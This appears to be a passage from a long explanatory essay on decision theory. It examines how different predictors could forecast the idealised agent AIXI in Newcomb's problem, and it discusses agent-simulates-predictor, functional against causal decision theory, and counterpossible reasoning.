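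Leaving out the policy also protects AIXI from an impossibility theorem. Hoang separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides, and calls a decision counterfactually bad if the agent's own beliefs imply that another option is better. According to the theorem, there is a problem with *n* options in which any agent that gives every option a nonzero probability must put a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* on counterfactually bad decisions.

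The proof uses the game with *n* boxes described earlier. Omega puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box that the player gives a probability of 1/*n* or less of opening. There is always such a box, because *n* probabilities all above 1/*n* would add up to more than 1. Suppose there are four boxes, and she gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The prize is then in box 3. She can work this out, so she rates box 3 above the others, but she still thinks there is an 80% chance that she will open a different box. If she had given box 3 a probability above 25%, Omega would have put the prize elsewhere.

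The ten-box game against TDT uses almost the same trick as Hoang's, but its Omega consults a simulation of TDT whoever is playing, so only TDT is at a disadvantage. Hoang's Omega consults each player's own beliefs, so a player can't avoid the disadvantage by following a different decision theory.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, whose environment cannot respond to its expectations about its own actions. Hoang writes this condition as

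$$E[R\mid X,\;P(X)=p]=E[R\mid X,\;P(X)=q]$$

for an action *X* and any probabilities *p* and *q*. It follows that if AIXI chose at random, its expected reward would be the average of its actions' values, weighted by how often it took each one. No mixture can beat the best single action, so AIXI never sees a reason to randomise. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, suppose that Death knows only the man's probabilities and that survival is worth 10. If the man stays with probability *x*, his expected payoff is 20*x*(1 − *x*). This is zero if he is certain to stay or certain to flee, and reaches its maximum of 5 if he tosses a coin.

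Hoang does not regard AIXI's avoidance of the theorem as much of an advantage. Others can study an agent that is part of the world and use what they learn against it. AIXI avoids the theorem only because its framework assumes this doesn't happen.

The same assumption prevents AIXI from representing a penalty for its type. Suppose the payment really is *f*(*a*, *L*), and the opaque box is empty for any agent labelled AIXI. The label *L* is 1 in every game AIXI plays, so the payment it faces is *f*(*a*, 1), which depends only on its action. An Omega that leaves the box empty because it dislikes AIXI, one that foresees two-boxing, and one that has run out of money all give AIXI the same payoffs. The corresponding programs may differ in length and in what they predict about other players, but they all predict that AIXI's own box is empty.

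AIXI could still learn that Omega treats other players according to type, because their code and labels are part of AIXI's environment. It could also learn that Omega never pays a robot with a red sticker and that the robot it controls has one. If AIXI could peel off the sticker before Omega filled the box, it would treat the sticker as an obstacle to getting the money. But it would only be learning about the robot's sticker, and none of its hypotheses can represent Omega withholding the money because the agent choosing the robot's actions is AIXI.

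## How AIXI could be predicted, and what each predictor pays for

A perfect record shows that Omega can predict players, but not how. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a text on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's website, the predictor has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong. Omega could achieve this by running a copy of each player, by reasoning about the player's design, or by noticing that players of one sort nearly always choose alike. These methods agree about most players, and the cases where they disagree reveal whether Omega pays for the choice or for the type. AIXI is difficult for any predictor because no computer can run it.

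Below, "standard AIXI" means AIXI on a UTM that gives action-reading programs less than a thousandth of the weight, so the agent takes both boxes.

### How far AIXI is from computable

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) analyses how hard it is to compute AIXI's action. It uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems into levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest level contains problems that a program can solve and then stop. Limit-computable problems are higher up. For these, a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled. An example is whether some other program ever stops. We can run that program, guess "no" while it keeps going, and switch to "yes" if it stops. Every guess is right from some point on, but if the answer is "no", we never find out for certain.

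At the next level, written Δ⁰₃, even endless guessing works only with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI lies no higher than this level, and that in general it isn't limit-computable. The difficulty is that when two actions have exactly the same value, a machine that can only estimate the values may never be able to confirm the tie, and its guess may switch between the two actions forever. If the machine may choose any action within some small amount ε of the best, its guesses eventually settle.

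Ties matter little in Newcomb's problem because standard AIXI values two-boxing at up to $1,000 more than one-boxing. If the difference is close to $1,000, two-boxing is the only action within $500 of the best, so an ordinary computer could approximate AIXI and its guesses would eventually settle on "both boxes". But Omega has to fill the box or leave it empty at a particular moment, and it can't know whether the guesses have settled by then. They might be wrong for a long time, because an action-reading program that reruns its universe takes longer to return a percept than a program that stores the contents of the box, so the approximation would count it later. On a UTM that gave such programs enough weight to make AIXI one-box, Omega might see only "both boxes" for as long as it waited.

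### An Omega with an oracle

During the 2014 debate on LessWrong, one commenter asked what source code an Omega would need to predict AIXI. Another replied that it would have no source code in the usual sense, but that we can suppose without contradiction that it has a halting oracle. A machine with a halting oracle can solve any limit-computable problem and halt once it has the answer. Given AIXI's UTM and history, this Omega can find an action whose value is within $500 of AIXI's best, and AIXI will take that action. Omega would need a stronger oracle only if the two choices were exactly tied.

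AIXI's hypotheses do not include an Omega that calculates AIXI's choice exactly. Its environment programs have no oracle, and as Wyeth and Hutter point out, AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers. AIXI may still make no wrong predictions, because "the box is always empty" is a very short program that fits every game in which AIXI takes both boxes.

So AIXI takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. The payoff is output-based, because Omega calculates what each player will choose and uses nothing else about the player. The oracle also lets Omega predict someone who thinks for a trillion years before taking one box. A predictor with a time limit would fail on that player, but Omega gets the answer without waiting and fills the box.

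### Predictor and player with the same oracle

A halting oracle lets Omega predict the player here because the player doesn't have one. As *Reflective Oracles* explains, a machine with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program but not, in general, another machine that consults the oracle.

The paper uses Matching Pennies to illustrate the difficulty. In this game, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. If both were deterministic and each could foresee the other's choice, neither could settle on a choice. Omega faces the same problem with a player who works out its forecast and does the opposite.

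A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering some questions at random. Each question is whether a program *M* returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer either way, with any odds. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether it will itself return 1 with a probability above one half, then returns the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be false, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so both answers are allowed.

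The contrary player can be written in the same way, and it one-boxes half the time. The oracle answers Omega and the player independently, so Omega fills the box half the time whatever the player chooses. The player averages $500,500, and Omega is right in only half of the games. A reflective oracle guarantees that the forecast and the choice have matching probabilities, but it does not make every player predictable.

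Reflective AIXI is entirely predictable in this game. *Reflective Oracles* gives a recipe for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, whose payoffs lie on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent imagines a coin that lands on 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(u(1)-u(0)+1\big)$$

where *u*(1) and *u*(0) are the expected payoffs of the two actions. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. When the agent considers an action, it replaces only its own output and leaves any other copy of itself in the world as it is.

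The recipe can be applied to Newcomb's problem. Let 1 stand for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, let *s* be the probability that Omega's copy of the agent one-boxes, and let $1,001,000 count as 1. Then

$$u(1)=\frac{1{,}000{,}000\,s}{1{,}001{,}000},\qquad u(0)=\frac{1{,}000{,}000\,s+1{,}000}{1{,}001{,}000}$$

The difference *u*(1) − *u*(0) is −1/1,001 for every value of *s*, so the coin lands on 1 with probability 500/1,001, or about 0.4995. Because this is below one half, the oracle must answer no, and the agent takes both boxes. Omega's copy does the same, so *s* is 0 and the opaque box is empty. Reflective AIXI averages over many possible worlds but treats its own action in the same way, so it should also leave with $1,000, unless it gives enough weight to worlds that read its action.

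Game theory gives the same result. Suppose Omega is a second player who scores a point for a correct forecast. Two-boxing pays more whatever Omega does, so in the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, the first player takes both boxes and Omega leaves the opaque one empty.

This pairing is also closer to something a machine could run. Wyeth and Hutter note that one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a machine that flips coins can approximate reflective AIXI ever more closely, but nobody has shown this for AIXI itself without allowing an error of ε. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to players who know neither the rules of the game nor their opponents' strategies, and finds limit-computable strategies that still converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

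This Omega pays for the player's probability of one-boxing. Two players with the same probability have the same chance of a full box, however they arrive at that probability, so the payoff is output-based.

### An Omega that runs out of time

Without an oracle, Omega's simplest option is to run the player's program for as long as it can. In 2014, a commenter proposed a "Conservative Finite Omega", which simulates the player for a long but limited time and fills the box only if the simulation shows by then that the player will one-box. No player can leave this game with $1,001,000, but a player who one-boxes leaves with nothing if the simulation didn't show this in time.

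The commenter supposed that AIXI knows how this Omega works. To predict AIXI, Omega then has to simulate AIXI's own simulation of Omega, which contains another simulation of AIXI, and so on without end, until Omega runs out of time. AIXI has no time limit, so it can follow Omega's calculation to the point where it stops and conclude that the opaque box is empty. It then takes both boxes.

An Omega with an oracle can compute AIXI, but none of AIXI's hypotheses matches that Omega. If Omega instead has a time limit, it is an ordinary program, so AIXI's hypotheses include an exact model of it, but it has no exact model of AIXI.

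Two-boxing is also the best AIXI can do here. Even if AIXI ran on a UTM that makes it one-box, no simulation could establish that choice in time, so this Omega would leave the opaque box empty and one-boxing would get AIXI nothing. An action-reading program, which predicts a full box for one-boxing, is wrong about this Omega.

The time limit makes the payoff type-based. Suppose Omega allows a billion steps. One program returns "one box" at once and gets $1,000,000. Another counts to two billion before returning "one box" and gets $0. The two programs have the same policy and differ only in speed. Two-boxers get $1,000 whether they are fast or slow, so comparing only two-boxers would not reveal the effect of speed.

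The commenter thought one could describe AIXI as penalised for being too smart, and added that an even smarter agent would start its program with a line that makes it one-box when it meets this sort of Omega. That line would work because it is quick to run. A UTM on which AIXI always one-boxes wouldn't help in the same way, because Omega would still have to evaluate AIXI's formula to learn that it one-boxes.

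AIXI's payoff depends heavily on what Omega does when time runs out. Suppose Omega fills the box unless it has established that the player will two-box. AIXI then predicts that the box is full, takes both, and gets $1,001,000. A quick program that two-boxes gets only $1,000. This payoff also depends on the agent's type, but here it favours AIXI.

### Reasoning about AIXI without running it

We can often predict what a program will do without running it. One commenter remarked that if AIXI wanted to beat him at chess, he could predict with great confidence that it would win, though he obviously couldn't predict its moves. The same commenter proposed a "More Intelligent Finite Omega", which looks for an argument about the player instead of simulating it. Against AIXI its argument has three steps:

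1. AIXI can simulate Omega accurately, so it will have worked out that the box is already full or that it is already empty.
2. In either case, AIXI will calculate that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.
3. AIXI will therefore take both boxes.

Omega predicts that AIXI will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty, and AIXI takes both. If Omega had predicted that AIXI would take only the opaque box, the prediction would have been wrong, because AIXI would have taken both boxes even with the opaque box full.

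The commenter who proposed the time-limited Omega at first suspected that this argument was circular, because Omega appears to rely on AIXI's knowledge of a conclusion that Omega has yet to reach. But the second step holds for both possible conclusions, so Omega doesn't need to know which one AIXI will foresee. On reflection, the commenter accepted the argument.

The first step requires both that AIXI can simulate Omega and that it is confident Omega's program is the right model of the game. It must be confident enough that programs which read AIXI's action have less than a thousandth of the weight. Someone who expects those programs to have more weight has no reason to accept the conclusion. Omega would then have to estimate their weight, and if it were close to a thousandth, no short argument would show what AIXI does.

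Others objected that an uncomputable agent might outsmart a computable predictor by working out where Omega will go wrong. Omega could err by filling the box when AIXI is going to take both, or by leaving it empty when AIXI is going to take one. If AIXI foresees a full box, it takes both and gets $1,001,000, so the first mistake is possible. But AIXI also takes both if it foresees an empty box, so an Omega that leaves the box empty is never wrong about standard AIXI, however well AIXI understands it. AIXI gains from its foresight only against an Omega that sometimes fills the box for it, such as the one that does so by default when time runs out.

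A contrary player can outsmart any computable Omega whose program it can run. AIXI has more than enough computing power to do the same, but it has no reason to.

A predictor can reliably predict AIXI's choice in Newcomb's problem without running a second copy of the agent, because that choice follows from one comparison. A person could base her choice on anything, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name had an odd number of letters. Some conclude that reliable prediction would require a simulation so detailed that it amounted to a second copy of her, which may be true of a person who chooses in this way.

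Omega must still take the UTM into account, because the second step of the argument fails on some UTMs. Omega can apply Leike and Hutter's theorem about dogmatic priors without running AIXI. If the dogma is to one-box, and following it is worth enough to meet the theorem's condition, Omega can conclude that this AIXI will one-box and can therefore fill the box. The time-limited Omega leaves the box empty, so the same AIXI gets nothing.

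A reasoning Omega can also read the program that counts to two billion and see that it ends by outputting "one box". For players whose choices it can establish, the payoff depends only on their output. But no computable method can establish every program's choice, so there will always be some one-boxers whose boxes it leaves empty only because their programs are hard to reason about.

### When the agent simulates the predictor

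Decision theorists had already considered a player who can compute its predictor, in a problem they call "agent simulates predictor". LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists posts on the subject, including one that cousin_it dated to 2011 and a later one with a title questioning whether the problem is "fair". The puzzle is that more computing power seems to hurt the player. A player with little computing power can't work out Omega's forecast and may reason that one-boxing goes with a full box. A powerful player calculates the forecast, treats the contents as settled, and takes both boxes. A weak Omega can foresee this by reasoning, so the powerful player finds the box empty.

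*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by the user orthonormal, makes this precise. Its player, like the version of UDT described earlier, searches for proofs about its payoffs, starting from the highest. Omega looks for a proof of what the player will do, and fills the box if it finds a proof of one-boxing.

The proofs use either Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, or ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory. ZFC is strong enough to prove that everything PA proves is true. In each case, one side has more computing power and searches PA proofs of any length, while the other has stronger axioms but searches only ZFC proofs up to some length *N*.

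| | Omega searches | Player searches | Player takes | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega has more computing power | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length *N* | One box | Full |
| Player has more computing power | ZFC proofs up to length *N* | All PA proofs | Both boxes | Empty |

Suppose Omega has more computing power. The player's search is limited, so its calculation must end, and PA can prove the result by tracing it step by step. ZFC can also prove that PA is never wrong about such calculations. Together, these facts give the player a short proof that it will one-box if and only if PA proves that it will. Omega fills the box under the same condition, so the player finds a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the player finds no proof of anything better, so it one-boxes and receives the $1,000,000.

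Now suppose the player has more computing power, enough to trace Omega's limited search to the end. If Omega filled the box, the player finds a proof that taking both leads to $1,001,000. If Omega left it empty, the best result the player can prove is $1,000, again from taking both. The player therefore takes both boxes either way. Omega has a short proof of this, so it leaves the box empty.

A commenter on the post pointed out that PA, the powerful player's system, can't prove that Omega's system is consistent, and that two-boxing might therefore be the right response to what this player knows. The commenter still found it worrying that the player can prove that one-boxing would get it nothing but can't prove that one-boxing would get it a million.

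Against a computable Omega, AIXI looks much like the powerful player. It can follow Omega's calculation, it takes both boxes, and a much weaker Omega foresees this. But being too powerful doesn't explain why AIXI loses, because the proof-based player one-boxes once Omega has more computing power, and standard AIXI does not. AIXI takes both boxes even against an Omega with a halting oracle, which is far beyond anything AIXI can simulate. The proof-based player can use a proven connection between its choice and the forecast, while AIXI can only feed an action into programs that either ignore it or read it. Giving Omega more computing power doesn't change those programs' weights.

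Hutter defined a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only candidate programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. It needs roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps to choose an action. With 100 bits and a million steps, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps a second about three times the age of the universe. Because the number is finite, an Omega with enough computing power can predict AIXItl's choice by running it.

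AIXItl can't simulate this Omega, because Omega's calculation takes far longer than any candidate program may run. AIXItl ranks its candidate programs by the expected reward it can prove they will earn, using AIXI's definition of expected reward. It should therefore usually take both boxes when AIXI would, although its limits could make it miss the better action. If it takes both, Omega will have left the opaque box empty, and AIXItl gets $1,000. The payoff is output-based for every player that Omega has time to run.

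### Judging players by resemblance

Many real predictions are guesses based on how similar people have behaved, with no simulation or proof. A commenter in the 2014 debate told a story about an eccentric billionaire, Mr. Psi, who plays Newcomb's game with a visible $1 and a possible $1,000 in the opaque box. His assistant first interviews each guest for hours about their background, religion and favourite philosophers. In 463 games he has forecast one-boxing 71 times and been right 40 times, and forecast two-boxing 392 times and been right 247 times. One-boxers have averaged $216 and two-boxers $113, which seems a good reason to take one box.

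The guest then looks through the files and finds that Mr. Psi ignores every answer except one. He puts the money in the box for theists and leaves it empty for atheists.

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Theists | 40 players, $1,000 each | 31 players, $1,001 each |
| Atheists | 145 players, $0 each | 247 players, $1 each |
| Average | $216 | $113 |

Within each group, two-boxers did $1 better. One-boxers did better overall only because a larger share of them were theists. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. An ordinary Omega's record has the same pattern if we sort its players by forecast, since two-boxers do better both among players with a full box and among those with an empty one. But an ordinary Omega sorts players by what they are going to choose, while Mr. Psi sorts them by religion. He gives a one-boxing theist $1,000 and a one-boxing atheist nothing,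 so his payoff is type-based.

Suppose Omega treats AIXI as Mr. Psi treats atheists. It has watched 1,000 AIXIs on various UTMs play the game, and 990 took both boxes (these numbers are made up). From then on it leaves the opaque box empty for anything it recognises as AIXI. If later AIXIs behave like the earlier ones, it will predict 99% of them correctly.

Standard AIXI takes both boxes and gets $1,000, the same amount it would get from an Omega that had calculated its choice, so it loses nothing by being sorted by type. The 1% of AIXIs that one-box do lose money. Each finds an empty box and gets $0, while a program of another design that made the same choice might get $1,000,000. The classifier can also err in a player's favour. If most lookup tables take one box, a table that takes both gets $1,001,000.

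Omega can reduce these errors by sorting more finely. If it groups AIXIs by UTM and history, every member of a group makes the same choice, except possibly in a tie, because AIXI's formula then determines the action. A classifier this fine predicts choices, and its payoff is output-based, at least among AIXIs.

AIXI may exploit a cruder classifier. Suppose Omega sorts players by whether they returned a lost wallet the week before, because most past players who did so then one-boxed. If AIXI learns this in time, it can return the wallet, find the opaque box full, and take both boxes. If enough agents did this, returning a wallet would stop being evidence of one-boxing, and Omega would need a better sign. Returning the wallet would achieve nothing against an Omega that calculated AIXI's choice directly.

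### Four players against six predictors

Four test players bring out the differences between the predictors:

- standard AIXI, which takes both boxes
- an AIXI whose UTM makes it take one
- a slow one-boxer, which counts to two billion before answering
- a lookup table with the entry "both boxes"

The time-limited Omega stops after a billion steps and leaves the opaque box empty if it is unsure. The classifier predicts that AIXIs will take both boxes and that slow programs and lookup tables will take one. The larger computer has time to run every player it must predict. Reflective AIXI and AIXItl replace AIXI where the table indicates, and we assume that the one-boxing version of each one-boxes with certainty.

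| Predictor | Standard AIXI | One-boxing AIXI | Slow one-boxer | Two-boxing table | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a halting oracle | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Output-based |
| Reflective oracle (reflective AIXI) | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Output-based |
| Time-limited simulation | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | Type-based |
| Reasoning from the definition | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Output-based where Omega can settle the choice |
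| Classification by resemblance | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Type-based |
| Larger computer (AIXItl) | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Output-based within Omega's time |

Standard AIXI gets $1,000 from all six predictors, so you can't tell from its payment which kind it has met. The one-boxing AIXI's payment is more informative, because that agent gets $1 million from the predictors that find out what it will do and nothing from the time-limited Omega or the classifier.

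The two failures have different causes. The time-limited Omega penalises slowness. It treats AIXI and the slow one-boxer the same way, and would do the same to any one-boxer that took too long. The classifier fills the box for the slow one-boxer but not for the one-boxing AIXI, because it predicts each agent's choice from the group the agent belongs to.

### Type as evidence

Every Omega that predicts AIXI uses the fact that the player is AIXI. The reasoning Omega starts from AIXI's definition, and even the Omega with an oracle needs to know which formula to evaluate. Using a player's type to predict its choice is different from paying it less because of its type.

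To take a familiar comparison, a car insurer may charge young drivers more because they have more accidents. If a young driver installs a device that records careful driving and the price falls to what other careful drivers pay, the insurer was using age as evidence of how the person drives. If the price stays high whatever the device records, the insurer is charging for age itself.

To tell whether Omega uses type as evidence or penalises it, we can suppose that Omega learns for certain what a player will choose. If it used type only as evidence, it would now ignore type, filling the box for the one-boxing AIXI and leaving it empty for the two-boxing table. If it penalised type, it would still leave the box empty for the one-boxing AIXI. Mr. Psi's files don't show which he does. He might have noticed that theists one-box more often, as they do in his records (56% against 37%), or he might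 just dislike atheists.

Until Omega is certain what AIXI will choose, a predictor that treats the agent's type as evidence of its choice can make exactly the same payments as one that penalises AIXI for its type. An AIXI that takes one box gets nothing from either, because the first predictor groups it with AIXIs that take both boxes and the second penalises every AIXI. Better information about its choice would lead the first predictor to pay it the million, but would make no difference to the second.

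## What "if AIXI had taken one box" means

During the 2014 debate, one commenter objected to an Omega that predicts AIXI by reasoning from its definition. The commenter said such an Omega doesn't really predict anything and might as well leave the opaque box empty and make sure AIXI knows. Another commenter replied that an always-empty box would be a different game, because other algorithms get the million from this Omega. On this view, the missing million is a "direct consequence" of the AIXI algorithm's output, not a punishment for being AIXI. The first commenter asked how that could be true if Omega never evaluated the algorithm. The answer was that Omega can reason about an algorithm without fully evaluating it.

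That answer is right but incomplete. Someone can know that 7¹⁰⁰ ends in 1 without multiplying it out, because 7⁴ is 2,401 and every power of a number ending in 1 also ends in 1. If they bet on that digit, their bet depends on the value of 7¹⁰⁰ even though they haven't calculated it. Omega's forecast can depend on the value of AIXI's formula in the same way.

Omega fills the box or leaves it empty before AIXI acts, so AIXI's action can't cause what is inside. It affects only whether AIXI gets the visible $1,000. Omega's forecast and AIXI's action both follow from AIXI's definition, its universal Turing machine and its history, much as a drop in air pressure leads to both a falling barometer and a storm, though the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

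Anyone who says that the loss depends on the output therefore has to say what would have happened if the output had been different. The second commenter did this earlier in the thread, saying that if the AIXI algorithm were to output "one box", it would get a million dollars.

### Three ways to suppose it

"If AIXI had taken one box" can mean at least three things. On the act reading, only AIXI's action changes, and Omega's forecast stays the same. On the formula reading, the value of AIXI's formula changes wherever anyone computes it or reasons about it. On the replacement reading, a different agent, or an AIXI with a different UTM, was already in AIXI's place when Omega made its forecast.

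| Reading | What changes | What stays the same | Opaque box | Payoff for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | AIXI's action | Omega's forecast | Empty | $0 |
| Formula | The value of AIXI's formula, everywhere | Omega's method | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Replacement | The agent that plays | Omega's method | Full, if Omega foresees choices | $1,000,000 |

AIXI got $1,000, so one-boxing would have cost it $1,000 on the act reading and gained it $999,000 on the formula reading. On the replacement reading, the result depends on when the replacement happens, because a one-boxer who took AIXI's place after Omega had left would open an empty box.

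The act reading is how people ordinarily talk about boxes. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what would happen if a player facing an empty box took only that box. By the normal rules of English, she would get an empty box, because nothing she does can affect its contents. Schwarz grants that another answer is possible when the predictor, Omega, is highly reliable. We can then reason backwards from her choice. If she had taken one box, Omega would have foreseen this, so the box would have been full. Philosophers call this backtracking. People also do it in everyday life, for example when they say that if Anna had caught the early train, she would have had to get up at six.

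Yudkowsky and Soares object to the act reading. They imagine Carl, who follows CDT, leaving a perfect predictor with his $1,000, and being asked what would have happened if he had taken one box. Carl says he would have left with nothing, but that would mean the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

They argue that this way of thinking also leads Carl to turn down good offers. In Death in Damascus, suppose that Death is a perfect predictor, that survival is worth $1,000,000 to Carl, and that someone offers him a truly random coin for $1. Tossing it to choose a city would give him a 50% chance of survival, and he knows that without it he is certain to die. But when Carl imagines going to either city, he holds Death's location fixed, so one of the cities always seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival, and he declines the coin.

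The act reading has a further complication for AIXI, whose action is the value of its formula. The action can change while the value stays the same only if something goes wrong between the formula and the robot's arm, such as a flipped bit in a cable. That is possible, and AIXI would get $0. But the flipped bit changes what the robot does without changing AIXI's output, so we can't use this case to learn whether the loss depends on the output.

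Yudkowsky and Soares think that a follower of CDT always imagines her action changing while her decision function still returns the old answer. Schwarz disagrees, and says that when she considers taking one box, she imagines her decision function also returning "one box". That makes sense for a person, who might have reasoned differently, but AIXI's formula has only one value once the UTM and history are given.

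This difficulty arises for people who know that AIXI is a formula and ask what would have happened if it had chosen differently. AIXI doesn't face it, because its environment programs don't contain its formula, so nothing in them rules out one-boxing.

### A formula with a different value

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the formula reading with their example of two calculators. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, we can be fairly sure the other will too, even if its design is different. A cosmic ray might cause an error in one, but that only weakens the connection. They say two systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on that function. The systems need not share a history, since humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe could build calculators that agree.

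They distinguish subjunctive dependence from mere correlation. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink, so neither colour depends on the other. Causal dependence, by contrast, is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator had shown a different number, a scribe copying down its answer would have written a different number too. Levinstein and Soares (2020) also base FDT on subjunctive dependence in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

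FDT can represent Newcomb's problem as a graph in which the output of the agent's decision function has arrows to both its action and Omega's forecast. To consider one-boxing, the agent sets the output to "one box" and recalculates everything the arrows lead to. The forecast therefore changes along with the action, and the agent one-boxes. CDT sets the action instead, and the action has no arrow to the forecast, so the forecast stays fixed.

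For AIXI, the graph would need arrows from the value of its formula to both its action and Omega's forecast. Omega wouldn't need to compute the formula, since Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a predictor that accurately models the agent's function without implementing it.

The value of AIXI's formula is a mathematical fact. Suppose that action-reading programs have 1/10,000 of the weight. By the earlier calculation, AIXI then compares an expected gain of $100 from one-boxing with the $1,000 it would give up, and takes both boxes. For the formula to return "one box" instead, 100 would have to be greater than 1,000, or some program's length would have to differ from what it is. Both are impossible, so "if AIXI had taken one box" begins what philosophers call a counterpossible, a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition.

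The payoff depends on where we suppose the mathematics changes. If only the last step of AIXI's formula goes wrong, Omega still concludes that AIXI will take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and AIXI gets $0. If 100 is greater than 1,000 throughout mathematics, Omega's argument may change, but so may every other calculation, including that of AIXI's payoff. AIXI gets the million only if we stipulate that Omega's forecast changes with the formula while the rest of mathematics stays the same.

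The arrows in FDT's graph encode this stipulation. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given and say that working out such graphs from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

The problem may not have a solution. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an earlier paper that Soares co-wrote, asks which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would violate by producing a different output, and concedes that the question may not be meaningful. Schwarz has three more specific worries:

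- Mathematicians suppose falsehoods when they prove something by contradiction, but they then accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
- Someone who supposes the falsehood presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that it is false. Their beliefs then no longer obey the rules of probability.
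- If a decision function gave a different answer in one problem, it isn't clear whether its answers to other problems would stay the same.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, tried to make such reasoning precise, first with graphs and then with a search for proofs. The first of these worries applies to ordinary proofs, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false. If we can prove that AIXI takes both boxes, we can also prove "if AIXI takes one box, it gets $1,000,000" and "if AIXI takes one box, it gets $0".

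Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about the twin prime conjecture being false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent may only need to work out how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output, which could be easier than reasoning about impossibilities in general.

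The comparison with a conjecture works best when nobody knows the answer. An agent that is still deliberating doesn't yet know what it will choose. But people who ask about AIXI after the game already know that it took both boxes.

### A different agent

Schwarz doesn't see why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Some possible agents do choose A, so this supposition doesn't contradict any mathematics. Applied to AIXI, it gives the replacement reading.

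Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, a variant of FDT in which the agent asks, "what if I made my decisions using a different function?" They reject it because Omega has predicted the function the agent actually uses. If the agent imagines using another function while Omega still predicts the old one, her choice and the prediction may not match. To make them match, she has to imagine that the old function behaves like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

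This reply does not settle the case where Omega examines the player. If a one-boxer had been in AIXI's place from the start, Omega would have examined the one-boxer and filled the box, and no mathematical fact would have been different.

The reply is stronger when the other party is a copy of the agent. Suppose two copies of an agent both defect in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and get $1 each. On the replacement reading, we replace one copy with an agent that cooperates, and the new agent gets nothing because the remaining copy still defects. On the formula reading, we suppose that the algorithm they share returns "cooperate", so both cooperate and get $3 each. The two readings therefore disagree about this game, although they agree about Newcomb's problem when Omega examines the player.

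Schwarz gives an example in which supposing a change everywhere seems to be a disadvantage. A man who follows FDT is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, his father might well have had none, and the man would not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so by FDT he should have children. If he supposed only that he was the kind of person who has no children, his father's choice would stay the same, and he could avoid the misery.

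In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek traces the two suppositions to an ambiguity in the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm". The sentence "the number of planets could have been seven" is similarly ambiguous. It is true if it means that there could have been seven planets, but false if it means that the number eight could have been the number seven. "The agent's decision algorithm" can likewise mean whichever algorithm the agent uses in the imagined situation, or the particular function it actually uses. A different output is impossible only in the second sense.

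Kocurek, a supporter of CDT, thinks the first meaning is arguably enough for FDT to give the recommendations its supporters want, including one-boxing. FDT needs the second meaning only if the agent is certain which function it runs and would stay certain even while supposing that the function had a different output. Most people do not know their own decision algorithm, but an artificial agent with access to its source code might.

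The name "AIXI" is ambiguous too. If it refers to the formula with a particular UTM and history, AIXI could not have taken one box. If the name refers to whichever AIXI is playing with Omega, AIXI could have taken one box, because the player might have been an AIXI whose UTM makes it one-box.

The earlier argument, that if AIXI takes one box then a deterministic universe must have begun differently, is a form of backtracking. No initial state can change the value of a formula, so for AIXI the argument leads either to the replacement reading or to an AIXI with a different history.

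Kocurek also thinks we can make sense of counterpossibles when we do need them. Some accounts use impossible worlds, and others extend causal graphs to mathematical facts. On Kocurek's account, someone who supposes a mathematical falsehood temporarily reinterprets the words that express it. The theorist's own terms keep their usual meanings, so the probabilities can still obey the standard rules, which answers Schwarz's worry about them.

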